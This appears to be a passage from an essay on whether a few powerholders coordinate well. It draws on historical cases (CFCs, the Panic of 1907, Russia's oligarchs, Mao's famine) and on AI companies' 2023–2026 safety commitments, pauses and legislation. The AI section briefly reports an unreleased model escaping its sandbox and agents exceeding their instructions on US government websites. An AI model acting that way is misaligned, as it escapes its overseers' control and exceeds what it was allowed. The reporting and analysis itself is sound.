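Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, explains that the treaty's members agreed not to trade CFCs, or products containing them, with countries that stayed out. A country that tried to free-ride would lose suppliers and export markets, and this threat was effective enough that members never had to carry it out. The treaty also limited each country's consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports, so that a country couldn't meet its target by closing its factories and importing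 CFCs instead. From 1990, a fund compensated poorer countries for the cost of complying. Rich countries had paid $2.27 billion into it by July 2007.

Far too many companies used CFCs for them to coordinate as the producers did. The electronics industry had insisted that it couldn't do without CFC-113, a cleaning solvent. But once a phase-out looked certain, manufacturers found other ways to clean circuit boards or redesigned the process so that the boards didn't need cleaning. According to Falkner, world consumption of CFC-113 fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992.

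Refrigerator makers had close ties to the chemical companies and were among the slowest to change. They waited for their usual suppliers to offer substitutes, some of which still harmed ozone slightly or contributed to global warming. Greenpeace then persuaded a nearly bankrupt East German manufacturer to build refrigerators that used hydrocarbons, and by 1996 hydrocarbon systems had 90 per cent of the German household market. The comparison isn't perfect, because replacing a refrigerant is harder than replacing a solvent. Still, a large and uncoordinated industry moved quickly once it faced a common rule, while the few chemical producers steered their customers towards products they wanted to sell.

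The big producers benefited from the treaty. They planned to specialise in different substitutes, which would limit competition among them, and governments rejected a rule that would have forced them to license the technology to poorer countries. Small producers, especially in developing countries, lost out. But Congress taxed the extra profits the big producers made as CFCs became scarce, and limited some of the substitutes. Elected legislators could do this because the producers, though few, did not control the government.

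Everyone else has benefited enormously. Every country has ratified the treaty, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The concentration of ozone-depleting substances above Antarctica has fallen about a third of the way from its peak to its level before the hole appeared. Scientists estimated in 2022 that the ozone layer would return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. The hole's size still varies with the weather. It was unusually small in 2025, but ABC News' *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) reports that it grew to 10.5 million square miles this September. NOAA (2026), the American agency that monitors the hole, attributes this to the weather and says the long-term recovery is still on track.

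### The Panic of 1907

In October 1907, New York's bankers had only days to act, whereas CFC producers had years to change their minds. Depositors were queuing to withdraw their money from the city's trust companies, which took deposits like banks but followed looser rules. A bank run can ruin even a sound institution, because it has lent out most of its money and can't repay everyone at once. The United States had no central bank at the time to provide emergency cash.

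J. P. Morgan, the country's most powerful banker, refused to save the Knickerbocker Trust, and it failed. Liberty Street Economics' *The Final Crisis Chronicle* (2016) calls Knickerbocker the second-largest trust company in the country and compares its collapse to that of Lehman Brothers in 2008.

The presidents of the other trust companies were few, knew one another and had an urgent common interest in stopping the run. According to American Heritage, Morgan told his partner George Perkins to get them to organise, but none would call a meeting. Each feared that people would take the invitation as a sign that his company was in trouble.

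Morgan was able to form a group of New York's strongest banks because nobody doubted that he was solvent. The Treasury Secretary, George Cortelyou, agreed to deposit government money in the city. According to EBSCO's *Panic of 1907*, the group did the work of a central bank for three weeks by supplying cash to the trust companies.

In early November the trusts were still in danger. According to the Morgan Library & Museum, Morgan summoned their presidents to his private library and quietly locked the front doors. Just after four in the morning, he announced that they would all sign a pledge to contribute a stated sum, and they agreed to lend $25 million. The run subsided over the following days.

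Morgan's intervention is probably the best historical example supporting the argument for concentration. One rich man with an excellent reputation gathered everyone whose consent was needed in one building and had an agreement by morning. No legislature could have done it as quickly. Morgan also solved the free-rider problem that had kept the trust companies from cooperating, since each president could see that the others were paying.

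But the pledge depended on more than the small number of trust companies. There had been just as few two weeks earlier, when they couldn't arrange a meeting. They also needed a leader, and locking the door probably helped.

The rescue also served Morgan's interests. A large brokerage was close to failing, and its loans were secured by shares in the Tennessee Coal, Iron and Railroad Company. Morgan arranged for United States Steel, which he had helped to create, to buy that company. President Theodore Roosevelt told the buyers that he wouldn't object, although the purchase gave the country's biggest steelmaker control of a competitor. The purchase may well have prevented another failure, but during the panic neither Roosevelt nor anyone else had time to check whether a less profitable solution would have worked.

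The rescue also didn't protect the public. Banks across the country restricted withdrawals for weeks. Moen and Tallman, in *The Panic of 1907*, write that the panic turned a recession into a contraction that only the Great Depression has exceeded. Morgan's group could save selected institutions in New York but had no way to create money for the whole country.

Many people praised Morgan, but some worried that one private citizen had decided which institutions would survive. In 1912 a congressional committee under Arsène Pujo of Louisiana began to investigate whether a "money trust" controlled American credit. It found that people from five New York banking firms held 341 directorships in 112 companies. Morgan testified that he had no such control and that he lent money based on a borrower's character. It is still debatable whether the bankers acted as a cartel, and the Federal Reserve Bank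 of St. Louis (2015) has made the question into a high-school lesson that uses extracts from the hearings.

Some bankers had also concluded that they needed a public institution. Moen and Tallman argue that the panic changed how members of the New York Clearing House, an association of the city's main banks, saw the value of a central bank. The trouble had started among trust companies that didn't belong to the association, and outsiders like these can bring down a small group however well its members cooperate.

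In 1910 Senator Nelson Aldrich and a few bankers met secretly on Jekyll Island, Georgia, to draft a plan for a reserve system that bankers would largely control. Congress didn't adopt it. The Federal Reserve Act of December 1913 borrowed many of its technical ideas but placed twelve regional banks under a board in Washington, appointed by the president with the Senate's approval. Morgan had died that March, so the country couldn't have relied on him again. A few people could still act quickly in a crisis, but they now held offices that Congress had created and could change.

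Public control didn't guarantee competence. The Federal Reserve did far too little as thousands of banks failed between 1930 and 1933. The economists Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz later argued that the old arrangements might have done less damage, because the bankers would have restricted withdrawals early, as they had in 1907. But Congress could reorganise the Federal Reserve after it failed, which nobody could have done with Morgan. Congress introduced deposit insurance in 1933 and reorganised the Federal Reserve in 1935.

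### Russia's bankers

Morgan and the trust companies wanted to stop a panic that threatened everyone, whereas the Russian businessmen who became known as the oligarchs wanted state property. In 1995 President Boris Yeltsin's government was desperately short of money, and the banker Vladimir Potanin proposed a scheme that became known as loans for shares. Banks lent money to the government, held shares in state companies as security, and could sell the shares if the government didn't repay.

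The government never repaid the loans. The banks that organised the auctions often won them, usually through companies they controlled, and found reasons to exclude other bidders. Potanin's bank obtained 38 per cent of Norilsk Nickel, a giant metals producer, for a loan of about $170 million after the organisers rejected a bid of $355 million. Mikhail Khodorkovsky's bank won 45 per cent of the oil company Yukos for $159 million. Boris Berezovsky and his partners gained control of another oil company, Sibneft, with a bid of about $100 million.

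Treisman (2010) re-examined these sales in *"Loans for Shares" Revisited* and agrees that they looked corrupt, but he finds that the stakes were a small fraction of the market, that most prices were in line with international practice, and that the scheme explains little of the rise in Russian inequality. Soviet-era managers gained more from privatisation than the oligarchs did. His findings weaken the popular story that a few bankers stole the whole economy, although the rigged auctions were still unfair to the bidders they excluded, even where the price was defensible.

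The banks couldn't sell the shares until after the 1996 presidential election. The Communist candidate, Gennady Zyuganov, was well ahead in the polls early that year, and if he won he might cancel everything. At the World Economic Forum in Davos that February, Berezovsky made peace with Vladimir Gusinsky, a media owner who had been his bitter enemy. About seven businessmen joined forces to re-elect Yeltsin. They paid for a professional campaign that spent far more than the law allowed, and the main television channels, including those that Berezovsky and Gusinsky controlled, supported him. In July Yeltsin won by 54 per cent to 40.

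We can't tell whether Yeltsin would have won without the oligarchs' help. Many Russians had their own reasons to fear a Communist government, and a Zyuganov presidency might have been worse for them. But the episode shows that a few rich people can coordinate quickly, even if they hate each other, when they all stand to lose a fortune. Like the firms that colluded in laboratory markets, the oligarchs were protecting gains that came partly at other people's expense. After the election, Yeltsin made Potanin a deputy prime minister and gave Berezovsky a senior post on the Security Council.

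The alliance lasted about a year. In July 1997 the government auctioned a quarter of Svyazinvest, the state telephone company, and this time it wanted to sell to the highest bidder. After Potanin's group outbid Gusinsky's, Gusinsky and Berezovsky used their newspapers and television channels to attack the ministers responsible for the sale, several of whom lost their jobs over the following months. The owners had found it easy to unite against Zyuganov, but they had no agreed way to divide the remaining state assets, and no court or leader whose ruling all of them would accept. In August 1998 the government defaulted on its debts, and several of the oligarchs' banks collapsed.

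Berezovsky then helped bring Vladimir Putin to power, apparently expecting him to be manageable. After winning the 2000 presidential election, Putin signaled to the owners that they could keep their companies if they stayed out of politics. Gusinsky and Berezovsky left the country within a year and lost their television channels.

Khodorkovsky stayed active in politics. He gave money to opposition parties, discussed selling a large stake in Yukos to an American oil company, and in February 2003 confronted Putin about official corruption in front of television cameras. Armed officers arrested him that October. The authorities then billed Yukos more than $20 billion in taxes and auctioned its main production business, which ended up with the state oil company Rosneft. Khodorkovsky spent ten years in prison. In 2014 an arbitration tribunal in The Hague concluded that the tax claims were really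 meant to bankrupt Yukos and take its assets.

The other owners did little to defend him, although the same thing could happen to any of them. Their business association wrote to Putin to express concern but did nothing more. Any owner who protested alone could lose everything, so each had a reason to keep quiet and hope that the government would stop at Yukos. Sibneft's owners withdrew from an almost complete merger with Yukos, and in 2005 they sold most of their company to the state gas company, Gazprom, for $13 billion. Logvinenko (2018) writes that the government jailed or exiled several oligarchs from the Yeltsin period and greatly expanded its role in the economy between 2003 and 2005.

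This was the same free-rider problem that keeps large groups from coordinating, and here a very small group failed to solve it. The owners had coordinated in 1996 because supporting a sitting president was fairly safe, unlike opposing one.

Many Russians also thought the owners' wealth was stolen, so few objected when the state took some of it back. The owners had helped keep a weak president in office and had done little to build the independent courts that might have protected them from a strong one.

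Guriev and Rachinsky (2006), in *The Role of Oligarchs in Russian Capitalism*, describe a more favourable argument that the oligarchs were the only available counterweight to a corrupt bureaucracy and the only Russian owners who could afford to invest in such a hostile environment. Yukos's oil production rose by more than half between 1999 and 2003, so concentrated ownership may have made some companies more productive. But the oligarchs failed as a counterweight the first time a president seriously tested them.

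### The Great Leap Forward

Russia's owners had one another as rivals, but by 1958 Mao Zedong dominated the Chinese Communist Party and had almost none. The year before, the party had punished more than half a million people as "rightists", many of whom had criticised it at its own invitation. Mao now proposed to overtake Britain's industrial output within about fifteen years. Officials moved hundreds of millions of peasants into communes, where they ate in shared canteens, and took many of them away from the harvest to build dams or make steel, much of it useless, in backyard furnaces.

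The few leaders at the top agreed on this plan quite easily, and the party could carry it out in almost every village in China. Steps 1 and 4 of the argument for concentration therefore held almost perfectly. The plan failed because the leaders received false information and anyone who corrected it was in danger.

Local officials competed to report record harvests, since modest figures could end their careers. The government announced a grain harvest of 375 million tonnes for 1958, but the true figure was about 200 million. The state took a share of each harvest to feed the cities and pay for imports, so officials who had exaggerated had to hand over a share of the inflated figure. In 1959 the state collected about 40 per cent of the real harvest, up from about a quarter in 1957, and exported about 4 million tonnes. It later sold some of the grain it had collected back to the countryside.

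The famine was not simply a result of too little food. *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-61* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2010), an early draft, estimated that production in 1959 was 13 per cent lower than the year before, but almost three times what was needed to prevent famine deaths. The later version, *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015), adds that villages kept enough grain, on average, to avoid a severe famine if it had been evenly distributed. It also reports that, only in the famine years, more people died in rural areas that produced more food per person.

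Meng and colleagues attribute the pattern to how the state collected grain. It based quotas on the expected harvest, took a larger share from more productive areas, and couldn't adjust them when the harvest differed. Suppose everyone needs 130 kilograms of grain a year to survive, and harvests in two villages of equal size are 20 per cent lower than expected.

| Kilograms of grain per person | Productive village | Poorer village |
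|---|---|---|
| Expected harvest | 400 | 250 |
| Fixed quota for the state | 200 | 50 |
| What the state planned to leave | 200 | 200 |
| Actual harvest | 320 | 200 |
| What is actually left | 120 | 150 |

The productive village starves even though it grew much more food than the other. The two villages have 135 kilograms per person left on average, so everyone could survive if the state lowered the productive village's quota and raised the other's.

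Exaggeration makes this far worse. If officials in the productive village had predicted 500 kilograms per person, and the state had set the quota at 300 to leave the usual 200, the villagers would have kept only 20. In Xinyang, a prefecture in Henan province whose leaders had been especially enthusiastic, officials tortured peasants they accused of hiding grain and stopped people from leaving to beg. About a million of the prefecture's eight million inhabitants died.

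The leadership had a chance to limit the disaster. Reports of hunger had reached Beijing by early 1959, and Mao had begun to moderate some of the policies. That July, senior officials met at Lushan, a mountain resort, to discuss what had gone wrong. Peng Dehuai, the defence minister, had visited the countryside and seen that the official harvest figures couldn't be right. He wrote Mao a private and fairly respectful letter saying so.

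Mao had copies distributed and then denounced Peng at the meeting. If the army sided with Peng, he said, he would go to the countryside and raise another one. Forced to choose, the other leaders backed Mao. He dismissed Peng, and the party condemned more than 3 million members and officials in a new campaign against "right opportunists". After that, hardly anyone was willing to report a poor harvest. The government returned to its most extreme policies, and 1960 was the deadliest year of the famine.

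The people at Lushan were few enough to persuade one by one, and many of them probably knew that Peng was right. But none could safely say so unless the others did too, and Mao could punish them individually. Forethought suggests that even ten powerholders can correct one another, but that depends on them being independent equals. The men at Lushan owed their positions to a party that Mao controlled, so he was in effect the only powerholder.

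No one outside the party could object either. China had neither the competitive elections nor the free press that Sen credited with preventing famine. The authorities also restricted movement, so many peasants couldn't leave.

Meng and colleagues give a range of 16.5 million to 45 million famine deaths, or about 2.5 to 7 per cent of China's population at the time. The Chinese journalist Yang Jisheng estimated 36 million, and the historian Frank Dikötter at least 45 million. Few wars have killed as many people as even the lowest of these figures. The estimates differ partly because many deaths went unrecorded, and partly because researchers have to assume how many people would have died without the Great Leap. The lower they assume that number to be, the more deaths they attribute to the famine.

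The government began to import grain and relax the communes at the end of 1960, after millions had died. In January 1962 Liu Shaoqi, the head of state, told a meeting of about 7,000 officials that the disaster was mostly man-made, and Mao offered a limited self-criticism. But the officials had no way to remove Mao. Four years later he launched the Cultural Revolution, partly to get rid of colleagues who had turned against his policies. Liu died in custody in 1969 and Peng in 1974.

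## How the leading AI companies have coordinated

The heads of the leading AI companies don't depend on one another the way the officials at Lushan depended on the man they needed to contradict, so they are much closer to the independent equals that the argument for concentration is based on. There are only a handful of them, and several have known each other for years. Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI with Sam Altman, and Dario Amodei worked there before starting Anthropic. Altman and Amodei have both called for a slowdown in AI development. These companies' record of agreements is therefore the most direct evidence available, although it covers less than four years.

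### Public promises from 2023 to 2025

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised, among other things, to let outsiders test their models, to share information about dangers, and to protect the weights of unreleased models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run a copy. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024, for a total of 16.

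The companies readily made voluntary commitments to the White House, but their compliance was uneven. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored each company on what it had publicly disclosed about keeping its promises. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent. The average was a little over half, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero for protecting model weights. The White House had set up no way to monitor the promises, and some were so vague that it was hard to say what would count as keeping them.

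The scores measure disclosure, so a company that guards its weights well but doesn't say so publicly gets no credit. Still, security remained a problem three years later, when Anthropic cited it as a main reason for delaying a model.

The six highest scores, all at least 60 per cent, went to the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. This might mean that small groups whose members deal with each other regularly keep their promises better. But unlike Apple, these companies also built the kind of model the commitments were mainly about.

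At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a more specific promise, and four others joined later. Each would publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, setting out which risks it considered intolerable. It would not develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below that level. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counted 12 companies with published frameworks in December 2025, ten months after the deadline. They included all the leading American companies but none of the three Chinese signatories (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI).

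Publishing a framework is much easier than stopping work while rivals carry on, and two companies have since given themselves more room to continue. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026, TIME reported that Anthropic had dropped a pledge not to train a model unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance, partly because competitors were pressing ahead. Olson described a similar problem in intermediate groups, where each member watches whether the others are still contributing.

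### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* lists the four layers of protection the companies promised: technical controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. The Accord is voluntary and at most "morally binding".

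The Accord originally had no deadlines. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies agreed on some when they met the administration's AI task force on December 3.

| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
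| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

None of these dates has arrived, so it is too early to judge compliance. The controls are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, and the summer's incidents showed that this danger is real.

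But the deadlines will be easy to meet. A company can meet the second one by signing a contract because, as Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Each company also hires its own auditor, and a committee of its own board reviews compliance. This is still better than the 2023 commitments, which had no auditors.

The Accord also lacks signatures from three of the eight American companies that own or use most of the computing power for frontier AI: Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle.

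The signatories may have gained more from the Accord than the public did. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that on the day of the signing, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." If the Accord makes regulation less likely, the companies benefit whether or not the auditors ever find anything.

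### Pauses and delays

Stopping work costs a company much more than hiring an auditor, and in 2026 two companies did stop some of it.

On August 18, OpenAI announced that it was pausing some of its frontier training and moving resources to safety. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the change to a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and to early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyberattack ability. By September 11, Astra was on the market. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that demand was so high that OpenAI had stopped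 accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan.

OpenAI paused training again in September. By then it was reviewing several incidents in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that in one case they found public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* attributes the pause, which ended on October 1, to a research model that had gained limited internet access. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can halt a job's output within 35 seconds.

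These pauses support part of the argument for concentration. OpenAI's leaders could stop a dangerous activity within days, without persuading anyone outside the company. They also used the time to make changes that probably protect outsiders. But both pauses were short and followed the company's own failures, so they give little evidence of whether it would stop to prevent a danger before suffering any public embarrassment.

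Anthropic's delay is better evidence on that point. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced on November 30 that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. No incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

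Anthropic will also try a 14-day waiting period between training a model that advances the frontier and using it to help build better ones. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), Amodei presents this as a small step towards a speed limit on self-improving AI systems. He suggests that a future law start with a waiting period of 60 to 90 days.

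The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has modelled what each measure would achieve. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives these median estimates.

| Measure | What it postpones | By how much |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day waiting period, kept up as AI advances | AI that can fully automate AI research | about 2 weeks |
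| 14-day waiting period, kept up as AI advances | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | about 4 weeks |
| 60–90 day waiting period from January 2027 | AI that can fully automate AI research | about 2 months |
| 60–90 day waiting period from January 2027 | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | about 3.5–5 months |

By this estimate, a 42-day delay postpones the danger by about two or three days, because only the pretraining stops. Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods in the meantime, so the next model presumably starts from a better position. The forecasters think their forecasting model slightly underestimates the effect of the delay, and all of these figures are very uncertain.

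The estimate also measures only speed, so it would miss the benefit if six weeks of security work prevented a theft of the weights, which it could do without delaying any capability. Still, the delay probably was expensive for Anthropic and did little to slow the industry, as Gan's model of the AI race predicts for a company that slows down alone.

### Whether rivals followed

Amodei argues for acting alone because he expects other companies to copy what one company does, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that after a few recruits have done this, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

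Some practices have spread in roughly this way. Anthropic published a safety framework in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. The idea became a shared commitment in Seoul. More recently, Anthropic agreed to let independent evaluators work inside the company with nearly the same access employees have, and Amodei writes that the Accord encouraged similar steps across the industry. But he is describing his own strategy, and companies may adopt a practice for other reasons, such as pressure from governments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that a company trying to lead on safety by building the most capable models also pushes its rivals to build faster.

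There is no public sign that pausing has spread. OpenAI resumed training on October 1 and Anthropic's delay began in November, so their pauses did not overlap. When companies pause at different times, each lets the others catch up, and the race as a whole barely slows.

The leading AI companies have at least discussed coordinating. In September, Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, according to Siddiqui. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reports that in October he took them through three proposals the industry had discussed, and stresses how hard it would be to get every frontier developer to agree on one.

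On the day Amodei announced his delay, Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes shared safety standards. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they want the companies to agree on limits to how capable AI becomes, with safeguards in place before each increase. Altman and Brockman also write that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power", so they evidently don't want to solve the problem by having fewer companies.

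Two of the rivals, OpenAI and Anthropic, did act together in early December, after both had found weaknesses in cryptographic methods for keeping data secret. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026), they announced that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks, but they did not promise to stop the research. This is a good example of a few companies cooperating quickly in a way that protects everyone else. It was also much easier than a joint pause, because only two companies had to agree, the government was urging caution, and neither company gave up much business by keeping the details secret.

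### What rivals may legally agree

A joint pause might be illegal. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements between American competitors that restrain trade, and courts are especially hostile to agreements to limit output. Executives who make such agreements can go to prison for up to ten years. Companies that jointly delayed new models would be withholding products their customers want, which is similar to what a cartel does.

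Good intentions are not necessarily a defence. In the 1970s an American engineering society forbade its members to compete for contracts on price, because it believed cheap engineering could be dangerous. The Supreme Court ruled against the society in 1978 and refused to accept that competition itself could be unreasonable. Tolerance from officials may not help either. In 1940 the Court rejected oil companies' argument that their price-fixing was lawful because the government had known about it and let it continue.

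The courts' suspicion has some basis. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big carmakers of using an agreement to share research on pollution controls to delay their introduction, by making sure that no company installed a device before the others. The companies settled without admitting guilt. A safety agreement between AI companies could cause similar delays if it included a promise that none would adopt a costly precaution before the rest.

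No American court has ruled on an agreement to slow AI development, and a carefully limited one might survive an antitrust challenge. Companies can already do safety research together, as CFC producers did when they pooled their toxicity tests, and any company can pause on its own. Companies can also jointly ask Congress for a rule that binds them all, or ask the government to protect them from antitrust suits, as officials did for competing medical suppliers during the Covid-19 pandemic, using the Defense Production Act to let them coordinate.

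All the safer ways of agreeing to a joint slowdown therefore involve the government. Under present law, the consent of legislators, prosecutors and judges would also matter, so owners could not settle matters among themselves, as the argument for concentration assumes.

### Chinese models and the supply of chips

An agreement among American companies would also have to survive competition from China. Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If the American companies all stopped for a year and the Chinese ones didn't, the lead could disappear.

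Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them without the developer's permission. American companies including Airbnb and DoorDash already use these models, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (November 2026). Customers unhappy with a slowdown could switch to them, and developers could not recall the downloaded copies even under a later agreement.

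Adding the Chinese developers would not make the group enormous, but they answer to a different government. In September, Trump and President Xi Jinping made a start by agreeing to share information about AI dangers and coordinate on safety, although Trump then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", according to Condon.

Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety while restricting its access to chips. He thinks stopping AI development is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead, so it would require an international deal. He and his colleagues would pause AI research first, to buy time and show China that the United States was serious. If China refused to negotiate, they would resume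 as slowly as they could without losing.

Governments can use the supply of computer chips to bind AI companies that don't want to cooperate. Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of advanced chips, and few companies can make them. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only supplier of the machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most advanced AI chips, and Nvidia designs most of them. A government with power over any of these companies can decide who gets chips and on what conditions. The United States has restricted sales to China in this way since October 2022.

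The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024 despite the restrictions, with a median estimate of 140,000. Mowshowitz lists three bills on export controls that Amodei wants Congress to pass. One of them, the Chip Security Act, would require exported chips to include a way of checking their location.

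The chip supply chain is probably the best support for the claim that concentration makes rules easier to enforce. But the relevant concentration is in manufacturing, and it would help just as much if millions of people owned the companies. It also helps whoever writes the rules, whether an elected government or a group of owners who want to keep newcomers out.

### What legislatures have done

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares America's slow political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. Congress has moved slowly on AI. By December 2026, its members had put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, which Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes. None of them is law.

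| Proposal | Main differences |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Adam Schiff) | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies, liability for a model's unintended actions against others, and a power to require limits on how fast capabilities grow |

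All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models even if the company objects. No voluntary agreement has given outsiders that power. All three would also bind companies that never signed one.

But most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, so if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in about July 2028. Bills that haven't passed also expire when the present Congress ends in early January, so their sponsors will have to introduce them again. The Accord's first deadlines fall three months after the signing. Someone who expects dangerous AI within a year would have good reason to prefer a weak agreement now to a strong law in 2028, though the companies could also follow the Accord while Congress works on a law.

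Some legislatures have moved faster. In September 2025, 16 months after the Seoul summit, California required the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The governor had vetoed a stronger bill the year before, after much of the industry opposed it. California's legislature has 120 members, so the law's supporters had few people to persuade, and voters can replace those legislators. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed.

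The federal government has so far relied on cooperation. Newsday reports that a June 2026 executive order set up a system for checking the national security risks of the most advanced models for up to a month before release, but developers can choose whether to take part.

The owners disagree about what the law should be and have funded both sides. Brockman and his wife gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state regulation of AI. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports stronger safeguards. A few rich people are paying for both campaigns, so part of the delay in Congress may come from disagreement among the powerholders.

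The public seems to have been easier to convince than the argument for concentration implies. In a 2025 Gallup survey, a year before the companies signed the Accord, 80 per cent of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. But respondents gave up nothing by supporting safety in general, and they might feel differently about a particular law that raised prices or delayed a medicine.

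The Pew Research Center found in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that 59 per cent of American adults had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 62 per cent had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively.

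## Extreme concentration as a route to catastrophe

People who distrust AI companies or their government can still vote, strike, sue or switch to a competitor. Under extreme power concentration, a very small group would make all the important decisions and nobody outside it could check its power. The world is far from that today. As 80,000 Hours points out, no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income, and no company earns as much as 1 per cent.

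### When owners no longer need workers

The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow without limit, because the rich save more than other people and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, think he was wrong about the past but will probably be right about a fully automated future.

In the past, machines needed people to work them. A third hammer isn't much use to someone with two hands, so when the rich accumulated more machinery, the return on each machine fell and each worker earned more. This has helped keep the owners' share of income in rich countries between about 20 and 40 per cent.

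Suppose a country has 100 workers and its owners have *K* machines. If machines are useless without workers, output might be 300*K*/(*K* + 100). If machines can do everything workers do, it might instead be (*K* + 400)/3. The table shows how income is split between owners and workers if each machine and each worker is paid what one more would add to output.

| Machines | Owners' income if machines need workers | Wages if machines need workers | Owners' income if machines replace workers | Wages if machines replace workers |
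|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 67 | 133 | 67 | 133 |
| 400 | 48 | 192 | 133 | 133 |
| 3,200 | 9 | 282 | 1,067 | 133 |

In the first case, owners who build sixteen times as many machines lose most of their income, and wages more than double. In the second, the owners' income rises sixteenfold and workers gain nothing. Real wages might well fall, because nobody would pay a worker more than the cost of a robot that did the same job.

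The result depends on machines replacing people almost completely. Trammell and Patel expect that if some important goods still needed human labour, demand for workers could soar and workers' share of income might even rise.

Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. In America it is 0.42 for income and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and everyone earned the same return, the income figure would rise to about 0.75, well above the highest on record for any country, which is 0.63 in South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel expect automation to push income inequality higher still, because much of what poorer households own is housing, which automation wouldn't make more productive, and 42 per cent of Americans own no shares.

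The gaps would then keep growing. The fastest-growing companies often stay private, which shuts out small investors. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent. If two owners start with equal fortunes and one earns 20 per cent a year while the other earns 15 per cent, the first will be about eight times as rich after fifty years. A class of several thousand owners might therefore shrink.

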